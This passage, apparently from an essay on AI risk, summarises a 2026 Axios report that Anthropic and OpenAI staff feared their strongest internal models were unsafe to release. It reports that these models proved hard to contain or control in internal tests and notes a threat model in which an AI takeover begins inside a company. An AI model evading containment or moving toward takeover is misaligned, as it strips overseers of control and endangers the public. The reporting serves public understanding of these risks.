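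Eight days later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

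The report describes what employees believe, and outsiders cannot judge how close those models are to any of the five steps without the test results. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would protect the public from misuse but leave the most capable agents inside the company, where Cotra expects a takeover to begin. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.
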